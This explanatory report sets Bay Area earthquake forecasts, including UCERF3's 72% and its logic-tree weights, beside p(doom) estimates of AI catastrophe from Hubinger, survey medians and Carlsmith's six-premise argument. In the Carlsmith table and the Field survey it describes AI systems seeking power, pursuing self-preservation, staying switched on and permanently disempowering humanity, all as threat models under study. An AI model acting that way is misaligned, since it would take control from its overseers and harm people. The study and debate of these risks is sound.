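# Earthquake Probabilities and p(doom): What Estimates of Extreme Risk Mean and How Precise They Can Be

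## Two percentages: a Bay Area earthquake and an AI catastrophe

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably grave and permanent loss of control or prospects. An earthquake forecast gives the probability of an earthquake of at least a given size in a given region and period. Engineers and governments use these forecasts to decide how strongly to build, and hardly anyone objects that the earthquake has not happened yet. Critics often raise that objection to p(doom). AI has never destroyed humanity and could do so only once, so they ask what a percentage for such an event could mean.

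*Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (Aagaard, Blair and colleagues, 2016), a fact sheet from the US Geological Survey (USGS), gives a 72% probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the region before 2043. For scale, the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, which killed 63 people and damaged the Bay Bridge, had a magnitude of 6.9.

The AI number comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).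 He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

### Credence, frequency, forecast, prediction

A percentage can express either a credence or a frequency. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of cases in which an event occurs over many repetitions. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against p(doom), illustrates frequency with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662, Graunt calculated from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could repeat his calculation using the same records.

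Hubinger's figure is a credence. He presented it with the words "I personally think" and did not claim to have calculated it. The 72% is harder to classify. Seismologists compute it from past earthquakes and the movement of faults, which seems similar to Graunt's method, but the years from 2014 to 2043 will happen only once, so no one can count how often a large earthquake occurs in repetitions of that period.

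Both numbers are forecasts, not predictions. An earthquake prediction states that an earthquake will happen and, according to USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, must give its date and time, location and magnitude. No one can yet do this. A forecast gives the odds that an event will happen within a certain period. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network (PNSN)'s *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?* compares this to a 60% chance of rain on Saturday, which is also a 40% chance of no rain. USGS tends to use "forecast" for aftershocks and "probabilities" for its long-term figures, but its fact sheet presents the 72% as part of a 30-year forecast. Coxon's warning had a deadline but no odds, so it was neither a forecast nor a prediction.

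The term p(doom) began as shorthand, and partly as a joke, among rationalists, an online community that likes to assign probabilities to beliefs. The programmer Tim Tyler probably first used it, in a comment on the forum LessWrong in May 2009. It circulated there and among AI researchers for years before reaching newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers began to warn publicly about where AI was heading.

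### Size, place and period

The 72% chance of a Bay Area earthquake is specific to magnitude 6.7 and a thirty-year period. For the same region and period, USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake will occur* gives 51% for magnitude 7 and 20% for magnitude 7.5. The Los Angeles area has a lower chance than the Bay Area of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake (60%) but a higher chance of a magnitude 7.5 (31%), so which area is more likely to have "the big one" depends on the magnitude meant.

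The period matters as much as the other two. In 2026, USGS recalculated the Bay Area figure at the request of the *San Francisco Chronicle* and got 74.1% for the next three decades, The Inertia reported. White (2026) explained in *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing* that the number rose because no earthquake of that size had struck since the 2014 calculation and stress on the faults had kept building. The old and new figures do not contradict each other, because they cover different thirty-year periods.

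People often quote a p(doom) without specifying any of this. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Extinction needs no stated location because it has to happen everywhere, but a definition of collapse would have to include how many countries must collapse, and people who quote a p(doom) rarely specify this.

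An estimate can change a great deal depending on whether it measures extinction or loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* includes a statement that separates the two, by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September. Without more robust alignment, he wrote, he expects that people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and if that happens "most people could die". He treats the deaths as a possible consequence of losing control, and the death of most people would still fall short of extinction. In April 2023 Christiano had put about 50% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% on an AI takeover. Either figure could be taken as his p(doom). Both are also measured from when someone builds powerful AI, so neither is tied to a calendar date.

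A short definition is enough to make the event clear. Near the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) says he will use "x-risk" to mean extinction by AI. This definition lets him calculate the benefit of reducing the risk. If mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points, he reasons, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million (a thousandth of everyone alive). The same calculation would make no sense for a loss of control that killed no one.

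Hubinger was clearer than most because he named both an event, the death of all humans, and a period, the next decade, which runs from September 2026 to September 2036. Others then misreported the period. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later described his words as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The Irish Times' headline, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), gave the same date and also dropped "more than." The error most likely came from Coxon's post, which referred to the end of the decade and appeared next to Hubinger's in news stories.

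This is a bigger change than it looks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the danger were the same in every year. Ten per cent over ten years would then leave a little over 4% for the time up to the end of 2030. Going the other way, someone who believed in 10% by the end of 2030, and expected the same yearly danger to continue, would have to put about 22% on the full decade. And the danger probably isn't even. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported Hubinger as saying that current risks are low, which suggests that he puts less than an even share of his 10% on the early years. If so, the people who wrote "by 2030" at least doubled his estimate for that date without noticing. (Maxwell's summary also attached a condition, that proper safeguards are missing, which is absent from the sentence Hubinger wrote.)

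### The dispute of September and October 2026

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, by Axios' count, and Hubinger's reply made the story far bigger. Some observers saw the reply as a blunder, while others suspected it was marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. People also argued about the percentage itself, which is more relevant to this report.

Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that anyone who states a probability in public claims to have expertise and evidence, and that Hubinger lacked both. Journalists hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold contrasted this with the COVID debates, in which epidemiologists could study populations and earlier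 outbreaks and rely on well-tested biological mechanisms. He did not object to people giving warnings, but he wanted them to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number, because the number "has no evidence behind it".

Gold's complaint about expertise is weaker than his complaint about evidence. He pointed out that Hubinger left college in 2019, but a researcher with forty years of experience wouldn't have observed an AI extinction either. "No evidence" could mean two things. If it means that no one has a table of past cases, it is true, and Hubinger would presumably agree. If it means that nothing anyone knows bears on the question, it is much harder to defend. Hubinger gave a reason in the same post: his own company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. That is surely relevant to the danger, but it isn't enough to determine whether the estimate should be 10% or 3%.

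Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She contrasted it with the chance of rain tomorrow, which forecasters derive from physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a hundred years of safety data. In her view, a better method of calculation would not help because there is nothing to put into the equations, so the figure rests on the speaker's reputation. Some people who give such figures say something similar. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, and he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reported.

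In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) asked a different question, which was what these forecasts are for. People make forecasts as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help with a decision. Even an accurate forecast can fail to help with one. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but never asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. His objection would therefore still apply if someone answered Gold and Shendruk with excellent evidence for a p(doom), because the number might not help anyone choose what to do.

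### Three uses of the earthquake comparison

Defenders of p(doom) can use earthquake forecasts to answer the objection that one-off events have no probabilities. The Bay Area will go through the years 2014 to 2043 only once. A large earthquake will either strike in that period or not, and nobody will observe the forecast probability of 72%. People still find the number meaningful, and builders and insurers take it seriously, so a probability can be meaningful even if the event can't be repeated.

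That seems right, but it answers only the objection that an AI catastrophe can happen only once. The other half of the original complaint is that one has never happened, whereas the Bay Area had large earthquakes in 1906 and 1989. To answer that, a defender needs an example of a disaster without precedent. A reader of the LessWrong essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* suggested a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose intelligent inhabitants now see a moon-sized one heading straight for them. The reader argued that it would be crazy for them to call their chance of extinction unknowable, because they can apply their physics to a case they have never seen. The essayist agreed about the meteor but denied that AI resembles it. Everyone who studies the meteor accepts the same mechanics, so new observations move them all towards one answer. People who disagree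 about AI disagree about the mechanism itself, and the same news can move them in opposite directions.

Critics contrast p(doom) with earthquake probabilities. According to USGS, most earthquake probabilities come from the average rate of past events. Where a fault has no such record, scientists estimate how fast it slips and calculate how many years it needs to accumulate enough slip for an earthquake of a given size. P(doom) has no counterpart to either method. The academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same general point using car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often an event occurs, and AI extinction has none. They add, fairly, that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since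 no reference class is ever plainly the correct one and the analyst always has to choose. This is true of earthquakes too, so the critics' contrast is about how much data each number rests on, which can be checked, rather than about one number being real and the other fake.

*The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, a 2026 essay by a writer who grew up in the Bay Area, accepts the critics' whole case, calling the 72% and any p(doom) "not comparable quantities", and instead compares how communities live with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in the Bay Area. San Francisco passed a law in 2013 requiring owners to strengthen wood-frame buildings with weak ground floors, and residents keep emergency kits, but they stay and go on working. The essay suggests that the same habit may have carried over to AI, where people name a probability of catastrophe, design some safeguards and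 go on building. The habit is sound for earthquakes because no one can slow the build-up of strain on a fault, but many of the people who estimate the risk from AI are also building it.

The essay's best evidence that people can hear a probability without changing what they do is a 2018 experiment. Kazuya Nakayachi, Branden Johnson and Kazuki Koketsu gave 750 Bay Area residents different probabilities of a major earthquake over 10 or 30 years, ranging from 20% to an implied certainty. The stated probability made no difference to how large the residents judged the risk to be, whether they intended to prepare, or how much they supported protective policies. The experiment measured survey answers about earthquakes, so it is not evidence of what engineers at an AI company would do if their own estimate of catastrophe rose from 1% to 20%. The writer admits to having no proof that earthquakes shaped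 the industry's attitude, and thinks competition between companies probably explains more of it than geography does.

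## How seismologists calculate an earthquake probability

Critics of p(doom) often point out that an earthquake probability is based on data. The scientists who calculated the 72% published their method in detail, so anyone can check how much of the number comes from data. They estimate the average rate of earthquakes of each size in a region, convert that rate into a probability for a given period, and adjust the result for how long ago each fault last broke. Seismologists disagree about some of the choices in this method, and the published figure is an average over thousands of versions of the calculation.

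### The record of past earthquakes

The calculation starts with a catalogue of recorded earthquakes. The 72% comes from UCERF3, the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, whose catalogue runs from 1850 to 2011. It includes many small earthquakes but very few large ones. California's two largest in that period, in 1857 and 1906, were both on the San Andreas fault. Geologists extend the record by digging trenches across faults and dating the layers of soil that old ruptures broke. From such trenches, they estimate that the southernmost San Andreas last had a large rupture around 1680.

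Small earthquakes are so much more common that seismologists use them to estimate how often large ones happen. They rely on the Gutenberg–Richter law, named after the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter:

log N = a − bM

Here N is the average number of earthquakes of magnitude M or greater per year, and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. If b is 1, a typical value, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer.

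*Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, Version 3 (UCERF3)* (Field, Arrowsmith and colleagues, 2014) gives a rate of 7.9 earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or greater for California and a zone around it, with *b* equal to 1. The logarithm of 7.9 is about 0.9, so *a* is about 0.9 + 5 = 5.9. For magnitude 6.7 or greater, the law then gives log *N* = −0.8, or about 0.16 earthquakes a year. That is about one every six years somewhere in the region. For magnitude 8 or greater, it gives about one every 125 years.

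The magnitude 8 figure is much less certain. Faults have a limited area, so each region has a largest possible earthquake, and seismologists have to end the line there. Field and colleagues inferred a limit of about magnitude 8.4 from how fast the region's crust is deforming. With that limit, the average time between magnitude 8 earthquakes rises to between 207 and 216 years. The slip rates in the previous forecast, UCERF2, implied a limit of 8.15 and an average of 385 years. The same count of small earthquakes is therefore compatible with very different rates of magnitude 8 earthquakes. The law is also better supported for whole regions than for single faults, where the team found "serious challenges" to it.

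### From a rate to a probability

The simplest way to turn a rate into a probability is the Poisson formula:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

The term exp(−rate × time) is the chance that no earthquake happens in the period, so P is the chance of at least one. The formula assumes that earthquakes happen at random and at a constant average rate.

Suppose Bay Area earthquakes occurred independently and at a constant average rate. A 72% chance of an earthquake in thirty years leaves a 28% chance of none, so exp(−rate × 30) = 0.28. The rate is then about 0.042 earthquakes a year, and the recurrence interval, the average time between earthquakes, is about 24 years. The same rate gives a 35% chance of an earthquake in ten years. The thirty-year probability is less than the sum of the three ten-year probabilities (105%) because some thirty-year periods would have earthquakes in more than one decade.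 Each decade has a 65% chance of no earthquake, so the chance of none in all three is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 28%.

Under this formula, the chance of an earthquake in the next ten years is 35% whether the last one struck yesterday or a century ago, so an earthquake can never be overdue.

Most seismologists' instincts run the other way. In 1911 Harry Fielding Reid proposed the theory of elastic rebound, in which the slow movement of the Earth's plates strains the rock along a fault until it breaks. The rupture releases the strain, which then has to build up again. If that is right, the probability of another large rupture drops after an earthquake and climbs as the years pass. Renewal models express this mathematically:

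P = [F(T + t) − F(T)] / [1 − F(T)]

T is the time since the last rupture, t is the length of the forecast, and F(T) is the share of intervals between ruptures that are shorter than T. Dividing by 1 − F(T) accounts for the T years the fault has already gone without rupturing. To use the formula, seismologists need the average interval, the date of the last rupture, and a measure of how irregular the intervals are. If the intervals are very regular, the probability climbs steeply as T approaches the average interval.

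*Memories of the Future*, a textbook chapter on forecasting, compares this to a man waiting for a bus that was due at noon. The longer he waits, the more he expects it to arrive soon. But a bridge might have collapsed along the route, in which case a long wait is a sign that the bus isn't coming. An earthquake on a neighbouring fault can have a similar effect by changing the stress on the fault being forecast.

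### Four probabilities for Cascadia

Off the Pacific Northwest, the Juan de Fuca plate slides beneath North America along the Cascadia subduction zone. The last great earthquake there was in 1700. Some news reports have put the chance of another in the next fifty years at one in ten, and others at about one in three. *Is the coast toast?* (Stein et al., 2017) shows how both kinds of estimate can come from the same geological record.

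The record is one of the longest in the world. Large earthquakes set off underwater landslides that leave layers of sediment on the sea floor, and geologists have used these layers to date earthquakes over the past 10,000 years. The 18 intervals between these earthquakes average 530 years, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 271 years. But the earthquakes seem to have come in clusters, with gaps of 700 to 1,000 years between clusters. Within the latest cluster, which covers 1,500 years, the intervals average 326 years and are much more regular, with a standard deviation of 88 years.

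A forecaster therefore has to decide whether that cluster is still going on, and also whether to use a constant rate or a renewal model. For the chance of a great earthquake in the fifty years after 2017, Stein and colleagues got these results:

| | Whole record | Latest cluster only |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 9.4% | 15% |
| Renewal model | 7.4% | 41% |

The constant-rate figures are simply 50/530 and 50/326, a shortcut that works when the probability is small. (The full Poisson formula gives 9.0% and 14.2%.)

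The 41% takes into account the 317 years that had passed since the last earthquake by 2017. If the intervals follow a bell curve with the cluster's average and spread, about 46% of them are shorter than 317 years and another 22% end between 317 and 367 years. The earthquake hadn't happened by 2017, so the shorter intervals are ruled out and 54% remain. The probability of an earthquake in the next 50 years is therefore 22 divided by 54, or 41%. The same calculation with the whole record gives 7.4%, because the average interval is then 530 years, much longer than 317.

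The renewal model raises the probability if the cluster is continuing and lowers it if the whole record is the better guide. Whether Cascadia is "overdue" depends on which of these is true, and 10,000 years of sediment aren't enough to tell. More such data will come slowly, since the nineteenth interval could easily last another century or two.

### How UCERF3 was built

The Working Group on California Earthquake Probabilities faced choices like these for an entire network of faults. It calculated the result for every combination of options and took a weighted average. The group was a collaboration between USGS, the state's geological survey and the Southern California Earthquake Center. Much of the money for the forecast came from the California Earthquake Authority, a public insurer that must by law base its rates on the "best available science".

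UCERF3 has four parts. The fault model maps about 350 fault sections, with their depths and angles. The deformation model gives how fast each section slips. The earthquake rate model estimates how often each possible rupture happens on average, and the probability model converts those rates into probabilities for a given period.

The biggest scientific change was in the earthquake rate model. Earlier forecasts divided faults into segments and mostly assumed that a rupture would stop at a segment's end. But ruptures can continue further, as in the 1992 Landers earthquake in southern California, which ran through several faults. UCERF3 therefore divides the faults into more than 2,600 short pieces and allows a rupture along any plausible chain of them, which gives more than 250,000 possible ruptures. A computer then searches for a set of rates for all these ruptures that fits the slip rates,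 the trench records and the overall number of earthquakes in the region. Many sets fit, so the team sampled a range of them.

Allowing longer ruptures raised the estimated probability of the largest earthquakes. According to the California Department of Conservation's *UCERF3*, the chance of a magnitude 8 or greater earthquake somewhere in California within thirty years rose from about 4.7% in UCERF2 to about 7%. Estimates for some individual faults changed far more. The chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake rose from 8% to 25% on the Calaveras fault, east of San Francisco Bay, and fell from 32% to 9% on the San Jacinto fault in southern California. UCERF2's average for the Calaveras was below the lowest value that any version of UCERF3 produced.

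### The logic tree and its weights

A logic tree is a set of alternative models, weighted by experts, whose results forecasters combine into one forecast. UCERF3's tree has two fault models, four deformation models, five formulas for estimating an earthquake's magnitude from the area that breaks, and two descriptions of how slip varies along a rupture. It also has three values for the total number of earthquakes a year, three for the largest earthquake away from known faults, and two maps of where such earthquakes occur. These choices give 1,440 combinations. Each is used with four probability models, one with a constant rate and three renewal models, for a total of 5,760.

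An executive committee made the final decision on the weights, after a series of workshops and with advice from a scientific review panel. For the deformation models, it convened a committee of experts, who judged the four models by how well they fitted the geological evidence, satellite measurements of ground movement and the known motion of the plates. The experts disagreed about which test mattered most and suggested a wide range of weights. After further meetings, three of the models received 30% each. The fourth received 10%, because some of its high slip rates might have been an artefact of the method.

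The weights for the probability models came from "an informal poll" of participants at a January 2014 review meeting, according to *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)* (Field, Biasi and colleagues, 2015). The constant-rate model got 20%, partly because some participants thought elastic rebound had not been verified. The three renewal models, which differ in how irregularly they assume earthquakes recur, together got the other 80%.

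The poll mattered because the choice of probability model influenced the Bay Area's 72% more than anything except the total number of earthquakes a year. The paper gives the 72% as 1.12 times the constant-rate result, so that result must be about 64%. The official number would have been about 64% if everyone at the meeting had voted for a constant rate, and about 74% if no one had.

The effect on a single fault can be larger. The southern Hayward fault, on the east side of the bay, last broke in 1868. By 2014 it had gone 146 years without a large rupture, about 1.4 times its average interval in the model. Accounting for this raised its thirty-year probability from roughly 16% to 25%. The San Andreas on the San Francisco Peninsula last broke in 1906 and was only about halfway through its average interval in 2014.

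### The results and their range

Field and colleagues give these probabilities of at least one earthquake in the Bay Area in the thirty years from 2014:

| Magnitude | Weighted average | Lowest version | Highest version | UCERF2 average (from 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 or greater | 98% | 89% | 100% | 96% |
| 6.7 or greater | 72% | 52% | 94% | 67% |
| 7.0 or greater | 51% | 27% | 84% | 40% |
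| 7.5 or greater | 20% | 5% | 43% | 12% |
| 8.0 or greater | 4% | under 1% | 21% | 2% |

The 72% is the middle of a range from 52% to 94% across the tree's 5,760 versions. The team deliberately gave no margin of error, because a 95% confidence range would imply that the tree contains every reasonable model, "which we know is not the case". The true uncertainty could be wider than this range, although few of the versions come close to either extreme.

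The range is proportionally much wider for rarer earthquakes. The highest probability from any version is more than eight times the lowest for magnitude 7.5, but less than twice the lowest for magnitude 6.7.

Earlier official figures were close to 72%. USGS's *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999) gave 70%, and USGS's *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* (2003) gave 62%. When UCERF3 came out, KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported an increase from UCERF2's 63%. The table above lists 67% for UCERF2 because Field and colleagues recalculated its figure by their own rules before comparing the two. UCERF2 had counted an earthquake only partially if its rupture lay partly outside the Bay Area, and it had left out aftershocks. About four of the nine points between 63% and 72% therefore come from the change in counting rules rather than a change in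 the danger.

The other five points came from two changes in how the team treated time. It gave renewal models more weight than before, and for faults with no dated rupture, it began to count the years without a rupture since 1875 as time in which strain had been building. The newer estimate of the Bay Area's long-term rate is slightly lower. At a constant rate, UCERF2 would have given about 68% and UCERF3 gives about 64%.

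It also dropped a model that had lowered the earlier figure. Earthquakes around San Francisco have been less frequent since 1906 than in the decades before, and the model, which had 30% of the weight in UCERF2, assumed this lower rate would continue. The lull is still statistically significant, but nobody has a convincing explanation for it, and it could be a flaw in the old records. Keeping the model had "virtually no support" in the group. Dropping it may well have been right, but a group that took the lull more seriously would have published a lower probability from the same earthquakes.

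### Whether a newer forecast has replaced UCERF3

The 74.1% that USGS calculated in 2026 appears to come from running UCERF3 with a later starting date. The increase is due to the renewal models, because a constant-rate model ignores elapsed time and would have given the same answer as in 2014. The San Andreas went from 21.9% to 25.5%, The Inertia reported, and the Hayward–Rodgers Creek system is now at 34.3%. If the two faults were independent, the chance that at least one of them ruptures would be 1 − 0.745 × 0.657, or 51%, rather than the 60% you get by adding the two percentages. The region's other faults account for the rest of the 74.1%.

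*The USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. Time-Independent Earthquake Rupture Forecast* (Field, Milner and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer USGS forecast for the whole country outside Alaska and Hawaii. The forecast updates nearly all the components, and building codes will use it. It assumes constant earthquake rates, though the team plans to add renewal models later. It has therefore replaced UCERF3's long-term rates, but not yet the method behind the 72%. Building codes have traditionally used constant rates. The 2014 national hazard maps, for example, used the version of UCERF3 that leaves out the time since the last rupture.

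Field and colleagues hope that new research will eventually narrow the uncertainty. So far it has grown with each new model, which they take as a sign that earlier forecasts understated it. A panel of 19 scientists assessed the 2023 forecast in *Panel Review of the USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. Time-Independent Earthquake Rupture Forecast* (Jordan, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Four of the 19, including the chair, had also helped write UCERF3. Such overlap is common in this field because few people have the specialised knowledge to review a forecast.

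### What is measured, modelled and judged

The measurements behind the 72% are extensive. They include the dates and sizes of recorded earthquakes, the movement of the ground as satellites track it, and the distance that old ruptures have shifted streams and other features. They are also patchy. Only about 150 of the 350 fault sections have a slip rate that geologists have measured directly. On most faults nobody knows when the last large rupture happened, and the forecast relies on the fact that there has been none since 1875 or so. (Even that year is a compromise, since members of the group preferred dates from about 1850 to 1900. It makes little difference to the result.)

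Seismologists use models to estimate what they can't measure. No one could observe the average rate of each of the 250,000 possible ruptures, so all those rates come from the computer's search. The magnitudes of future ruptures come from formulas, and the effect of elapsed time comes from a theory that seismologists haven't been able to confirm for large earthquakes. According to USGS, the 72% also includes earthquakes on unknown faults. No one can measure how fast an undiscovered fault slips, so UCERF3 estimates the earthquakes away from its mapped faults largely from where smaller ones have occurred. In simulations, the method produces about 10% too many large ruptures over the long run, a known bias that the team left uncorrected because the other uncertainties are so much larger.

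Experts use their judgment to decide which models go on the tree and how much weight each one gets. They also estimate some of the inputs. If a fault had no measured slip rate, geologists could assign it to a slip-rate category based on how recently it had moved. For instance, a fault that had moved in the past 130,000 years but not in the past 11,000 went into the category of 0.2 to 1 millimetre a year.

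Expert opinion therefore affects the 72%, and an informal poll could change it by several points. But the team published each weight, gave reasons for many of them, and released the computer code. A seismologist who thinks elastic rebound deserves a weight below 80% can change it, rerun the forecast and see how much the probability changes.

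## How p(doom) figures are produced

Hubinger published no calculation for his 10%, so nobody can change a weight and recalculate it. Other people have published more of their method. Some ask a group for estimates and report the median. Some break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. A few look for past events that resemble the arrival of powerful AI and count how often those ended in disaster.

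### Asking experts and forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Participants estimated the probability of dozens of events, some as far off as 2100, wrote out their reasons and argued with one another in teams. Answers about 2100 can't be checked yet, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasons and for accurate predictions of other participants' answers, which they could judge sooner.

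According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. These are their medians for extinction caused by AI (the expert column covers only the AI specialists, about thirty people):

| By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
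|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither side had materially moved the other's views. Some participants later gave mundane reasons. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details of his own forecast. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate for such a complicated subject. But the format probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range questions and still drew opposite conclusions about the long run.

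Recruitment may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as an extreme danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including extinction by AI. That is a guess, and even if it is right, it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Their records so far don't show this either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate.

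The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median superforecaster gave only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. Anyone who has since come to expect AGI sooner has a reason to revise the 0.38% estimate too.

In late 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they had invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within a hundred years. The mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave very high answers. Journalists could report either figure as what AI researchers believe. The respondents know how to build AI systems, but nobody had tested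 their skill at forecasting. The researchers who did not reply may also think differently.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a survey of the beliefs behind such figures. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements and said how well they knew various technical terms. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, expected future systems to have no goals of their own, and thought we could always switch them off. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

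Concern about safety does not neatly separate these clusters. About 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field infers that safety researchers should start by explaining the basics. He may be right, but a lack of worry could also cause the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the first argument unconvincing has little reason to read the rest. Nearly a tenth of his respondents were safety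 researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and they would naturally be both worried and familiar with the concepts.

### Multiplying the steps

A survey answer arrives without its reasoning. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out his reasoning as an argument with six premises and gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether all six will hold by 2070:

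| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
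| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Raising the third premise alone from 40% to 80% would have been enough, since the product would then be 10.3%. A reader in 2026 who regards the first premise as certain and accepts the other five figures gets 7.9%.

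Carlsmith acknowledged that he held these numbers loosely. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Carlsmith also warned that the number of premises can affect the answer. People are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can reach at most 53% with six premises and 28% with twelve, even if the twelve describe the same events in finer detail. As a check, Carlsmith compressed his argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is limited because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer premises can also hide how many separate things have to happen.

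He also warned that people may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives an example from politics in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, or about a 2% chance of surviving them all. Trump won, and although 2% events do sometimes happen, Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. He probably erred by treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that help him in the later ones. Similarly, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards would have failed, and a forecaster has to take that into account when estimating whether the next ones would hold.

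### One survey and six answers

An estimate also depends on how the forecaster combines uncertain steps. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which the health economist Bates entered in a 2022 essay contest, adapts Carlsmith's argument and arrives at 1.6%. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probability of each step. The paper sets no deadline and assumes that someone builds AGI, so its results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

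Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%. Bates objected that this ignores how widely the answers vary. A computer therefore picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher.

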